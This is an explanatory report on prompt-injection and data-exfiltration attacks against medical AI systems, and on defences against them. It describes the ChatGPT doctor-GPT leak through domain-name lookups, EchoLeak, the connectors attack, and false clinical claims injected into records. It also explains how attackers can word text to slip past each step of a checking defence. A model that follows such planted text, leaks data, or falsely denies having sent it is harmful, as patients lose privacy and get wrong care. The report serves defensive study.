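An attacker can sometimes make a model send out data, without needing an open database like the one behind the patient chatbot that Madrid-García and Rujas examined. In *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), Check Point Research demonstrated this with a version of ChatGPT that acted as a doctor. The security company published its account on 30 March, after OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

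### A lab report with a second recipient

The demonstration used a GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone has customised with their own instructions, files and connections to other services. Other people can chat with it. Check Point built a "personal doctor" GPT and put the malicious instructions inside it.

A test user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results containing the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for help understanding the results. The GPT gave an ordinary-looking assessment. Meanwhile, a server that Check Point controlled received the patient's name and the assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered confidently that it had not.

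OpenAI doesn't let the builder of a GPT read other people's conversations with it, so the flaw gave a malicious builder new access. The attacker in Lee and colleagues' study, by contrast, already controlled the patient's browser. A builder could also have asked for the data openly through Actions, a feature that sends information to outside services once the user approves. Some patients would probably approve a request that seemed to come from their doctor's software, but the flaw let a builder get the data without any patient's approval.

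The attack also worked in a normal ChatGPT conversation if the user pasted in a malicious prompt. Every new message after that could leak. Check Point suggests that an attacker could advertise such a prompt as a productivity tip or a trick for unlocking paid features. People expect a trick like that to look strange, so they might not question a block of odd text.

### Domain-name lookups as a way out

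ChatGPT analyses files by running Python code in a container, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections from the container, but programs inside it could still look up domain names. A lookup works roughly like this:

1. A program asks a server called a resolver for the numerical address that belongs to a domain name.
2. If the resolver doesn't know the address, it passes the question along until it reaches the server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner can run.
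3. The owner's server receives the name the program asked about, including any part the program made up.

A program can therefore encode data in a made-up domain name and look up its address. The resolver forwards the name to the attacker's server as part of a normal lookup, so the container never connects to that server itself.

A domain name can hold only about 250 characters, so stealing a large file this way is slow. But the attacker can first have the model pick out the important details. A name and a short medical assessment fit into a few lookups, and they may be worth more to a blackmailer than the PDF.

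Replies to lookups can carry data too. Check Point used them to send commands into the container and got the results back the same way. Those commands and results never appeared in the chat, so they bypassed the model's safety checks.

The approval prompt didn't appear because it is part of Actions: when a GPT uses an Action, a dialog shows the user the destination and the data. The leak used a name lookup, which is not an Action, and nothing in ChatGPT treated it as a transfer of data that needed the user's approval. According to Check Point, this was because the model operated as if the container could not send anything out.

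Check Point doesn't explain why the model then denied sending anything. The same assumption may be the reason, since ChatGPT told the user that the file was only stored in a secure internal location. A malicious builder could also instruct a GPT to deny sending data. In either case, the model had no record of the network traffic, so the patient couldn't rely on its answer.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026.

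### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, sets out three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through a model. Willison is the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". In the doctor GPT, the conditions were:

- **Access to private data.** The patient uploaded the lab results and described the symptoms.
- **Exposure to an attacker's text.** The GPT's own instructions came from the attacker.
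- **A way out.** The container could look up domain names.

OpenAI's source and sink cover the attacker's text and the means of sending data out. Willison's version adds the data itself, which is useful because a designer can sometimes keep the data away from the model. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak but not every kind of harm, since a chatbot that can't send data out can still give a patient the wrong dose.

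A way for data to leave the system is the hardest of the three conditions to check. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by calling another service, loading an image, or offering a link for the user to click. OpenAI believed it had sealed the container, so a designer filling in a checklist would have marked that condition as absent.

### An incoming email and an uploaded document

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that worried Armitage, let an attacker steal data by sending an email. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account at the company and can only write to an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, its search retrieves the attacker's email, and an instruction hidden in it makes Copilot put confidential data into the web address of an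 image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker.

Microsoft had defences against each part of this attack, but it got past them all. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the email read like a normal request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The software blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have noticed a broken image at most.

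The ChatGPT connectors flaw, also from 2025, affected the feature that links ChatGPT to services such as Google Drive. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, an attacker hides an instruction in a document in tiny white type, and a user uploads the document for a summary. The instruction makes ChatGPT search the user's Drive for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and put them into the address of an image. OpenAI checked such addresses before loading the image, but the check accepted Microsoft's Azure storage service, where the attacker could keep an image and read the keys in a log of requests for it.

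According to The Decoder, OpenAI quickly fixed this flaw, which could leak only small amounts of data, not whole documents. A full chart would have been too long to leak, but a diagnosis is short enough that the limit would not have protected it.

| | Doctor GPT | EchoLeak | ChatGPT connectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the malicious text | The GPT's builder | An outsider who sent an email | The author of a document |
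| What the victim did | Opened the GPT and uploaded results | Asked Copilot a question | Uploaded the document |
| Private data within reach | The conversation and its files | The employee's emails and files | The linked Drive |
| Way out | Domain-name lookups | An image, through a Teams service | An image, on Azure storage |
| Fix | February 2026 | May 2025 | 2025 |

All three attacks meet Willison's conditions, but so would almost any similar attack, since a model can hardly leak data for an attacker without access to the data, the attacker's request and a way to send it out. Comparing the attacks is more useful for choosing defences. A model that ignored every instruction in emails and documents would have stopped EchoLeak and the connectors attack, but not the doctor GPT, where the malicious text was in the place reserved for the developer's legitimate instructions. Training a model to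 trust the developer over everyone else could even make that attack easier.

Blocking every route for sending data out would have stopped all three attacks. OpenAI and Microsoft had both tried to do this, but each attack used a route they had left open: domain name lookups, a Teams service and Azure images. The connectors flaw most closely resembles the referral letter with the added sentence. A patient who uploads a clinic's letter and asks what it means trusts whoever wrote it, as the user in Zenity's attack did with the uploaded document.

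### The separation in ChatGPT Health

Patients can avoid custom GPTs by using OpenAI's own health feature. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (7 January 2026), OpenAI promised a separate space for medical records, health apps, files and memories, and said that information from it would never flow back into a user's other chats. The company first offered the feature to a small group of users.

This separation kept private data out of ordinary chats. If a web page in an ordinary chat contained a planted instruction, the model could not fetch the user's medical records for it. Inside the Health space, though, all three conditions could still be present:

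- The model had access to the records, as it needed to.
- An attacker's text could arrive in an uploaded file, a web page or a letter in the records themselves. ChatGPT could also bring in context from the user's ordinary chats, according to OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Health?*
- Apps could receive relevant parts of the conversation if the user turned them on. OpenAI left them off by default and gave them an extra security review.

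The barrier therefore kept health data inside the Health space but did not stop an attacker's text from entering it. It also would not have protected the patient in Check Point's demonstration, who gave the lab results to a custom GPT outside that space.

OpenAI gave up most of the separation when it began opening the feature to all US adults on 23 July. The company explained in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that people with early access had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated space. Users can now let ChatGPT use their connected records in any chat. At launch, ChatGPT asked for permission each time unless the user chose to always allow it.

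That default changed in September. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, new connections now follow the user's general setting for plugins, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it. Users can still choose stricter options, including "Always ask". The old separation remains only in a project that holds chats and files from the earlier version.

In November, OpenAI extended the feature to Android, the desktop app and Dots, an assistant that offers reminders and suggestions without being asked, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*. The company also weakened its July promise not to train its main models on conversations that use connected health data, whatever the user's settings. Under its *Health Privacy Notice* of 19 November, OpenAI may use those conversations to improve its models, depending on the settings. The notice still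 excludes the synced records themselves.

The current design doesn't reliably remove any of the three conditions. Suppose a patient asks ChatGPT to find a restaurant that can accommodate her allergy, which is one of OpenAI's examples. That chat may combine her medical records, web pages written by strangers, and tools that can contact other services. She would see a prompt for permission to use her health data, but she has no way to know whether one of the pages contains a planted instruction.

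Before ChatGPT uses another plugin in a way that could disclose health data, OpenAI checks that the sharing matches the user's request, and for some sensitive actions ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm. This is a good check on the most obvious way for data to leak, but the doctor GPT and the connectors attack sent data through a name lookup and an image rather than a plugin's normal sharing function. OpenAI says it tests its safeguards with simulated attacks, but its July announcement gives no results.

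ChatGPT's memory can also carry health information between chats. ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from synced records, but it can create them from a conversation about those records, and those memories may then appear in a chat that has no permission to use Health. A patient can prevent this by turning memory off or by keeping health conversations in a project with its own memory.

The hospital's records are safer because ChatGPT can't write to them, and it can't write to Apple Health either. It can update its own list of the patient's current medicines when the patient asks, and it then displays a confirmation. An attacker might plant an instruction to remove apixaban from that list, and the patient would have to notice the confirmation to catch the change. None of the three demonstrations tested this.

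### Demonstrations and confirmed thefts

The published accounts of the doctor GPT, EchoLeak and the connectors flaw describe demonstrations by researchers, and none reports that a criminal used the flaw to steal patient data.

Some descriptions of these cases make them sound like actual thefts. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a real product. Their timeline records no use by criminals. The OECD's AI incident monitor, in *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents*, classes the connectors demonstration as an incident that caused harm, in an AI-generated explanation. Counting such entries as thefts would overstate the total.

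For the doctor GPT, The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of malicious use, while Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* says it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw. Both can be right, because a victim would have received a normal answer, no warning and a false denial, so a lack of complaints from patients is weak evidence that nothing happened. OpenAI could learn more from records of the container's name lookups before February, if it kept them. Check Point doesn't mention any search of such records.

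Criminals also have simpler ways to steal this information. The Hacker News reports that attackers have already released browser extensions that secretly copy people's conversations with chatbots. Such an extension can take a conversation about test results without changing what the model does, and neither OpenAI's fix nor the separate Health space would stop it. A patient worried about a leak should probably check the browser's extensions before suspecting the chatbot.

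## Checking clinical judgements against the patient's findings

Blocking the routes by which data leaves a system does not stop false medical claims, and filters often miss them. In *The Model Knows Better* (October 2026), Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner tested whether several models would catch such claims by discussing a case. Discussion gave little protection, so the team built a defence that compares each clinical judgement in the record with the patient's findings.

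### Several models, one record

A medical multi-agent system gives copies of a language model different clinical roles and has them work on a case together. *MDAgents* (2024) describes one that first rates each case's complexity. An easy case goes to a single clinician agent, and a harder one to a team of specialists or several teams. Another system, MedAgents, recruits specialists for every case. Each specialist analyses the question, and the group votes on a combined report and revises it until everyone agrees.

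Sakib and colleagues tested both systems on 591 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers several answers. The researchers picked a wrong answer at random and added a passage supporting it to the end of the description. They used eight kinds of passage. Two contained orders, such as to ignore earlier instructions. The other six contained persuasive material, such as an invented study, a fake alert from the hospital's software or a note about expert consensus.

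The targeted attack success rate is the share of correctly answered questions whose answers the attack changes to the one the attacker chose. Suppose a system gets 500 questions right, and the attack changes 120 of those answers to the attacker's choice and 20 to other wrong answers. The rate is 120/500, or 24%.

| System | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 28.7% | 52.2% |
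| MDAgents | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| MedAgents | 21.7% | not tested |

With Qwen, MDAgents had a small advantage over the single model only because it reduced the success rate of one blunt order from 80% to 58%. It did slightly worse than the single model against the other seven attacks combined. MedAgents offered some real protection, cutting the success rate of the expert-consensus note from 37% to 28%, but about one attack in five still succeeded.

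The Llama result is stranger, because a group vote ought to help. One of the persuasive passages, which led smoothly from the case to the wrong answer, misled the single Llama model 27% of the time but succeeded 50% of the time in MDAgents. If three agents were each misled 27% of the time, independently, a majority would be misled only 18% of the time (3 × 0.27² × 0.73 + 0.27³). MDAgents doesn't simply count votes, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but the discussion seems to have spread the false claim instead of filtering it out.

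The agents are not independent because they all read the same record. Without an attack, most agents on a Llama team agreed on a wrong answer in about one record in five. With the attacker's passage added, they did so in almost two-thirds of records, and the wrong answer was nearly always the one the attacker wanted.

Agents are also poor critics when there is no attack. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six medical multi-agent systems on 14,400 cases. In 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views during the discussion instead of returning to the evidence. In 29%, an agent's apparent authority distorted the final reasoning.

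A checker does much better if it can compare decisions with a source the attacker can't alter. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) had malicious assistant agents agree with one another to push an AI doctor towards harmful prescriptions. On 50 questions, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time. A verifier that compared the doctor's decisions with clinical guidelines restored accuracy to 100%. Those attackers controlled the assistants but not the guidelines, whereas an attacker who adds text to the record reaches every agent at once.

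### Defences that look for orders

Sakib and colleagues then tried seven existing defences. The table gives the targeted attack success rate in MDAgents, followed by its clean accuracy, which is the share of questions it answered correctly without an attack.

| Defence | How it works | Qwen: attack success / clean accuracy | Llama: attack success / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26.8% / 89.3% | 60.9% / 81.4% |
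| Warning | Tells the model that the data may try to change its instructions | 18.7% / 90.5% | 61.1% / 78.8% |
| Delimiters | Mark where the data begins and ends | 27.8% / 90.5% | 62.0% / 80.2% |
| Repeated instruction | States the task again after the data | 25.7% / 90.5% | 55.5% / 78.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | A small classifier flags suspicious records | 18.7% / 89.3% | 36.3% / 81.4% |
| DataSentinel | A trained model gets a test task with a known answer, which an injection tends to disrupt | 18.3% / 89.3% | 37.0% / 81.4% |
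| PromptArmor | A language model finds injected text, and software removes it | 15.0% / 90.7% | 23.9% / 80.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training teaches the model to ignore orders in untrusted text | not applicable | 54.7% / 61.9% |

PromptGuard 2 stopped both kinds of order completely, but it apparently caught none of the six persuasive passages, since their success rates were identical to those without a defence. The averages don't show this difference. A flagged record also gets no answer, which counts as a failed attack but doesn't help the doctor. Someone who only wanted to disrupt a hospital could add an obvious order to a letter so that the detector flags the record.

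Meta-SecAlign also worked better against orders than against persuasion. Compared with ordinary Llama, it reduced the average success of the two orders from 98% to 74%, but persuasive passages succeeded about 48% of the time with either model. It also lost much more accuracy when there was no attack, answering far fewer questions correctly than ordinary Llama. PromptArmor was the strongest of the seven overall and almost completely stopped the orders from working. But the expert-consensus note still succeeded 32% of the time with Qwen, compared with 38% without PromptArmor.

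That note said that a specialist consultation service had reviewed the case and recommended a particular treatment. Real charts contain many such sentences. The note gave no order that a defence could detect, and deleting every sentence like it would remove much of what doctors write for one another. Even if a hospital had known which defence worked best against this note, the note would still have succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

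### Claims that sound official

Larger studies have also found that models accept false statements written in clinical language. In February 2026, Omar and colleagues published tests in *The Lancet Digital Health* that used hospital discharge notes, short clinical scenarios and health myths from Reddit. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers added one false recommendation to each real discharge note. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice.

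Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted errors in discharge notes more often than errors in social media posts. HealthManagement's *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* adds that appeals to authority made models more likely to accept a false claim, while most other fallacies made them less likely to. Mount Sinai says the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, but the University of Nebraska Medical Center says it covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. An earlier paper by Omar and colleagues, which Sakib and colleagues cite, also found that models accept false details in clinical notes.

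*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect with 10,932 medical questions and 48,889 false claims, one written by a model to support each wrong answer. The claims varied in what they falsified, such as a numerical threshold or an exception to a rule, and in their apparent source. Across 11 model configurations, adding one false claim lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%.

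Claims had much less effect when they seemed to come from the patient, while an official source added little compared with no stated source. Of the answers that had been correct, 18.5% became wrong when the claim seemed to come from the patient, 65.2% when it had no stated source, and 69.5% when it seemed to come from a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure. This supports keeping track of which statements came from the patient. Doctronic's software failed to do this when it stored the false opioid dose.

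More reasoning didn't reliably help. With GPT-5.4, moderate reasoning reduced the share of correct answers lost to false claims from 39.6% to 36.1%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a higher reasoning level increased the loss from 61.7% to 65.0%, even though that model was the most accurate without false claims. In a smaller test on three models, explicitly warning them that the added material might be false reduced the loss by only 10 to 14 percentage points.

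A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the answers and judged that 34 (38%) were wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm. But 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, compared with 62% across the benchmark, so the share that could cause serious harm was probably lower than 38% across the benchmark.

### A check on a newborn exposed to HIV

The new defence grew out of a test by Sakib and colleagues. They took records in which a model had followed the injected passage and had the same model check that passage against the patient's findings. The model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of those records. This means it could usually identify the claim as unsupported when asked to check it, even though it had followed the same claim as part of the record.

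One of the cases concerns a newborn exposed to HIV. MDAgents correctly recommended zidovudine, an antiviral drug, to prevent infection. When the researchers added a note saying that experts recommended reassurance instead, MDAgents changed its answer to reassurance and follow-up. The defence then ran in four steps:

1. The labeler, a small model, read the record one sentence at a time. It separated observations, such as symptoms, test results and past treatment, from interpretations, such as diagnoses, recommendations and instructions. A statement that a detectable viral load put the newborn at high risk counted as an interpretation, and so did the false note.
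2. The screener received the interpretations and the system's answer. It looked for any interpretation that supported the answer or ruled out an alternative. The false note supported reassurance, so the process continued. If nothing had supported it, the answer would have stood.
3. The checker received the observations and the interpretations, but not the system's answer. It passed the statement about high risk, because the findings and medical knowledge supported it, and failed the false note.
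4. The software deleted the false note and left everything else in place. MDAgents answered again and recommended zidovudine.

The labels follow the divisions of a SOAP note. Separating the two kinds of sentence prevents the false note from being used as evidence for itself. In a test on 100 questions, the researchers removed the labeler and gave the checker the whole record. The expert-consensus attack then succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%. The second model in the 2024 cancer-image tests had a similar weakness.

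The checker is also instructed to disregard the source of a claim, whether a person, a guideline or an institution, so a note attributed to experts loses its main advantage. This is an odd rule for medicine, where a haematologist's opinion on clotting should count for more than a stranger's.

### Results on three benchmarks

The defence lowered attack success on every system and benchmark. Unlike the monitor that Hauke and colleagues tested, it does not need access to a model's internal activations, so a hospital could use it with a commercial model.

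| Benchmark | System | No defence | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 3.7% |
| MedQA | MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 4.2% |
| MedQA | MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 7.4% |
| MedMisBench, hardest questions | MDAgents, Qwen | 36.1% | 5.4% |
| MedMisBench, hardest questions | MedAgents, Qwen | 24.6% | 0.8% |
| MedMisBench, hardest questions | MDAgents, Llama | 43.4% | 5.3% |
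| MPIB, poisoned documents | MDAgents, Qwen | 26.5% | 14.1% |
| MPIB, poisoned documents | MDAgents, Llama | 33.3% | 19.9% |

The MPIB rows give the share of answers that a judge model rated as harmful, and the other rows give the success rate of targeted attacks. Clean accuracy on MedQA changed by less than half a percentage point. The check also worked for systems running on MedGemma, a medical model. In MDAgents, it lowered attack success from 54% to 6% on 100 questions.

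The Llama results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Qwen, which is better at these questions, did the screening and checking in every system. When Llama acted as the checker, it rejected 84% of the passages it had followed, which is encouraging, but the researchers didn't run the full defence with Llama in that role.

The weaker results on *MPIB* probably reflect its material. Most of its poisoned documents concern guidelines and research, and these may not describe a patient. The checker then has few findings to work with and has to rely on the model's background knowledge. The improvement doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge. With Qwen, the defence reduced the number of harmful answers from 154 to 82 according to the main judge, and from 145 to 76 according to a second judge.

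Surprisingly, the new check did worst against the crudest attacks. In MDAgents with Llama, the two orders still succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 2% under PromptArmor. The six persuasive passages succeeded 3% to 6% of the time with the new check, while four of them succeeded more than 30% of the time under PromptArmor. If combining the two defences gave the better result for each attack, the average success rate would fall from 7.4% to about 4%. The paper doesn't test them together, but running both looks like an obvious next step.

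### Attackers who know the defence or can try again

Three further attacks each targeted one step of the defence. In the first, the attacker worded a recommendation as a finding so that the labeler would mislabel it. In the second, the attacker argued against the other options without naming the target, to get past the screener. In the third, the attacker told the checker that someone had already verified the claim. In MDAgents with Qwen, the attacks succeeded in 3%, 13% and 7% of 100 cases, compared with 19%, 52% and 38% without the defence.

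A more persistent attacker did much better. It was a language model that was given the system's final answer and could rewrite its passage up to five times. It reached its target in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence, depending on the system and the starting passage, and in 54% to 84% without it. It wasn't told about the defence, so an attacker with both feedback and that information might succeed more often.

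Whether an attacker gets five attempts depends on the route. Someone who sends a hospital one referral letter will rarely see the summary the software writes from it, but a patient who uploads documents to a chatbot can read the answer and try again within a minute. The lower figures are therefore more relevant to the letter and the higher ones to the chatbot.

Most of the remaining failures happen at the checker. When MDAgents with Qwen followed the injected text in a MedQA record, the checker failed to reject that text 11.6% of the time. The system followed the injected text in 26.8% of cases, so these misses alone would give an attack success rate of about 3.1%, close to the measured 3.7%.

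### True notes that the checker removes

The checker can also reject a correct note. To measure this, the researchers added the expert-consensus note with the right answer in it. In MDAgents with Qwen, the true note raised MedQA accuracy from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence running. On the hardest MedMisBench questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but the defence reduced this to 52%, removing about two-thirds of the gain.

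The checker keeps a note only if it can confirm it, so it tends to remove true notes on questions the model doesn't understand. In 92% of the cases where removing a true note led to a wrong answer, the system also got the question wrong without the note. Doctors ask specialists for advice on questions they don't understand themselves, so the defence is most likely to discard that advice when they need it. The test exaggerates this loss because its notes state the answer to an exam question, which few real consultation notes do. Real specialists also usually give reasons, which might help the checker confirm their advice.

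Deleting every interpretation in a suspicious record is worse. In a small test, it lowered attack success further, but when the note was true, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 52% to 40%.

Sakib and colleagues propose giving the checker access to trusted clinical sources. Evidence from Zhou and colleagues suggests this could work if the model is good enough. On a set of very difficult questions, letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and verify its sources reduced the share of correct answers lost to false claims from 81.5% to 16.1%. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7%.

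On records without injected text, the defence intervened only about 1% of the time and changed 0.2% of correct answers. These rates would probably be higher in hospitals. An exam question mostly lists findings, whereas a real chart contains years of diagnoses, opinions and plans, some of which contradict one another, so the checker would have many more true judgements to reject by mistake.

Cost is a smaller problem. The extra calls cost about $2 per 1,000 exam-style records. If the price rose in proportion to length, checking a chart a hundred times as long as one of these records would cost roughly 20 cents.

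### A false laboratory value

The defence depends on accurate findings. Sakib and colleagues say that false laboratory values are outside its scope and that someone has to check them at the source. They didn't test what happens without such a check, but given its design, the defence would probably accept a judgement that matched a false value.

The attacker could instead replace the expert note with a sentence saying that a repeat HIV test on the newborn's mother was negative. The labeler would correctly classify this sentence as an observation because it reports a test result. The screener receives only interpretations, so the sentence would never reach it. If MDAgents then recommended reassurance and no interpretation supported that answer, the answer would go unchecked.

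If the checker did run, it would use the false result as evidence. The true statement that the newborn was at high risk might then fail the check, and the software would delete it, which would help the attacker. The attacker can't delete the detectable viral load elsewhere in the record, so a careful reader might notice the contradiction. But the checker judges interpretations, and no step checks whether findings contradict one another.

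The false statement about apixaban in the referral letter would probably get through in the same way. The labeler's instructions count medicines and completed events in a patient's care as observations. "A haematologist stopped the apixaban three weeks ago" describes a completed event, so the defence would trust it. The defence would check "A haematologist advised stopping the apixaban" because it is a recommendation, but an attacker could avoid that check by writing "stopped" instead of "advised stopping".

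| Text added to the record | Treatment by the defence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Experts recommend reassurance | Checks it as an interpretation | Tested on MedQA: this type of note succeeded in 5% of cases (MDAgents, Qwen) |
| A recommendation worded as a finding | Usually checks it as an interpretation | Tested on MedQA: 3% of cases (MDAgents, Qwen) |
| The mother's repeat HIV test was negative | Trusts it as an observation | Argument from the design |
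| A haematologist stopped the apixaban | Trusts it as an observation | Argument from the labeler's instructions |

A false finding takes more work to write than a false opinion. An attacker can write the expert-consensus note without knowing anything about the patient, but an invented result has to fit the rest of the chart. The extra work might deter someone who plants the same text in thousands of records, but it would hardly deter a clinic employee writing a letter about one patient.

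Misleading findings can change a diagnosis. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, gave nine models the evidence in a case one observation at a time and added an observation that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. Strongly misleading observations reduced final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than weakly misleading ones. They still influenced the models when they arrived after the genuine evidence was already sufficient. The study didn't involve an attacker or the new defence, but it gives little reason to expect a model to discount a false finding by itself.

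Software can catch some false values by comparing them with the original data. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) added errors such as a wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a misreported result to 416 records of an AI agent's work. The six language models acting as judges found misreported values the hardest to detect, and were worse at detecting them when shown the agent's reasoning. Combining the judges with a program that applied fixed rules to the full health record caught 97% of all the errors. However, the errors simulated mistakes by the agent, and the rules covered the kinds of error the study introduced, so an attacker who looked for gaps would probably evade detection more often.

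The same approach would work well for a letter that misquotes a result from the hospital's own laboratory. A program could look up the test by patient and date and flag any difference, without judging whether the number is medically plausible. It can't verify a conversation that a haematologist supposedly had three weeks ago, or a result from an outside laboratory if the hospital has no copy of the original. For the apixaban, someone would have to ask the patient or phone the haematologist before the operation.

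## Limiting what the AI system can read, write and send

Checking a record's contents will always miss some false statements. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published filters, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that defences based on prompts or fine-tuning offer no formal guarantees. A hospital should therefore assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and limit the damage the model can then do.

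### One letter and two agents

The agents that Liu and colleagues tested in *PhysicianBench* could search a record, create orders, appointments and messages, and write files. The model filled in the details of each request, including the patient and the recipient of any message. This was safe in the benchmark because each task ran on its own server, loaded with the record for that task. If a hospital connected the same tools to its live records without further limits, the model could make requests about any patient.

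Suppose the referral letter for the 71-year-old man with the bad knee contains a longer hidden passage. It tells the agent to read a neighbour's psychiatric notes, send the man's full history to an outside address, prescribe naproxen, and leave his blood thinner, apixaban, out of the surgeon's summary. Naproxen is a painkiller that makes bleeding more likely in someone taking a blood thinner. Suppose the model tries to do all of this.

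An agent that follows injected instructions can carry them all out if it has broad access. In a restricted design, the hospital's software gives the agent a token when a surgeon opens a patient's chart. The token works only for that chart, and the record server checks it at every request. The agent can save orders only as drafts and can send messages only to a fixed list of recipients. The software also logs everything the agent reads and does.

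| Instruction in the letter | Broad access | Restricted design | Limit that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the neighbour's notes | Succeeds | Server refuses | Single-patient token |
| Send the history to an outside address | Succeeds | Software refuses | Fixed recipients |
| Prescribe naproxen | Pharmacy receives the order | Surgeon receives a draft | Draft-only writing |
| Omit apixaban from the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | None |

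The token, like a fixed patient identifier for EHRAgent, limits access regardless of what the model requests. It can also expire. Bettelheim reports that Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and an executive at Imprivata, wants credentials that let an agent do a task only for a specified time.

In this example, an attacker who works at the clinic that sent the letter could still receive the man's history, because the agent needs referring clinics' addresses on its list of recipients to reply to them. A fixed reply template, with spaces only for the appointment date and the surgeon's name, would prevent this. The list also covers only the messaging tool. The doctor GPT leaked data through domain-name lookups, so the hospital would have to block the agent's other network connections too.

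Having the AI system draft changes for a clinician to approve prevents harm only if the clinician notices when a draft is wrong. Goh and colleagues recommend this arrangement for a discharge assistant, which could prepare changes to a patient's medicines but would need a clinician's approval to update the medication list or place a referral. Messages to patients should also need approval. Limiting who can receive messages is not enough, because any sensible list of recipients would include the patient, and a false message telling him to keep taking apixaban until the morning of his operation could be as dangerous as a false order.

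The log doesn't prevent these harms, but it helps the hospital investigate them. It has to include what the agent read as well as what it did, or nobody could trace the naproxen order to the letter. An investigator could then search other patients' charts for the same passage. The log would contain health data, so it would need the same protection as the record.

None of the limits in the restricted design protect the summary. The agent is allowed to read this man's chart and is supposed to summarize it, so it can leave out apixaban without exceeding its access.

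### A report generator before and after a redesign

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Liam Kearns measured how much a set of such limits helps. He ran his tests in May and June 2026 on an application that writes hospital reports, including some for Covid-19 cases. He used invented patient records, chest X-rays from a research collection, and five small, cheap models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

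In the original design, a single agent had every tool. The application built the agent's prompt from client-side copies of the data, which a logged-in user could edit. It also reused one conversation for all requests, so one user could get the agent to reveal another patient's report.

Kearns based the redesign on AI TRiSM (trust, risk and security management), a framework from the research company Gartner. He divided the work among four agents:

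- The **router** decides which agents and tools a report needs, and has no access to patient data.
- The **patient search agent** fetches the relevant records.
- The **X-ray agent** runs Covid-Net, an image classifier, and looks up the diagnoses attached to similar X-rays.
- The **document agent** writes the report.

The server now built the prompts, and no agent kept conversation history between requests. A program blocked any tool call that wasn't on the agent's list. Another screened each report request, partly by comparing it with 55 typical injection phrases.

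Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes. An attack succeeded if it changed the output in the intended direction. Editing the request on the user's side succeeded 59% of the time against the original design, and the redesign removed this route. The redesign also cut the success rate from 31% to 10% for text attached to stored X-rays, and from 42% to 25% for text in the chart's free-text fields.

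The results for the last two routes look very different when sorted by the attacker's goal:

| Goal | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through X-ray records | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Change the diagnosis, through chart fields | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Misuse a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

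The redesign stopped almost all attacks that needed something outside the agent's task. Seven attacks on the original design revealed patient records, and none did after the redesign. The tool attacks provide the best evidence for limits outside the model. In six of the seven that the redesign stopped, the model still attempted the forbidden call, and the program blocked it.

Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the Covid-19 diagnosis or its probability. Two were worded as physicians' notes giving a specific probability and worked on every model in both designs. Kearns suggests the chart fields remained so vulnerable because their text goes straight to the document agent, which is supposed to use it.

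The redesign also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%, but the median report took 5 to 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report. Cost rose by at most 20% for four of the five models.

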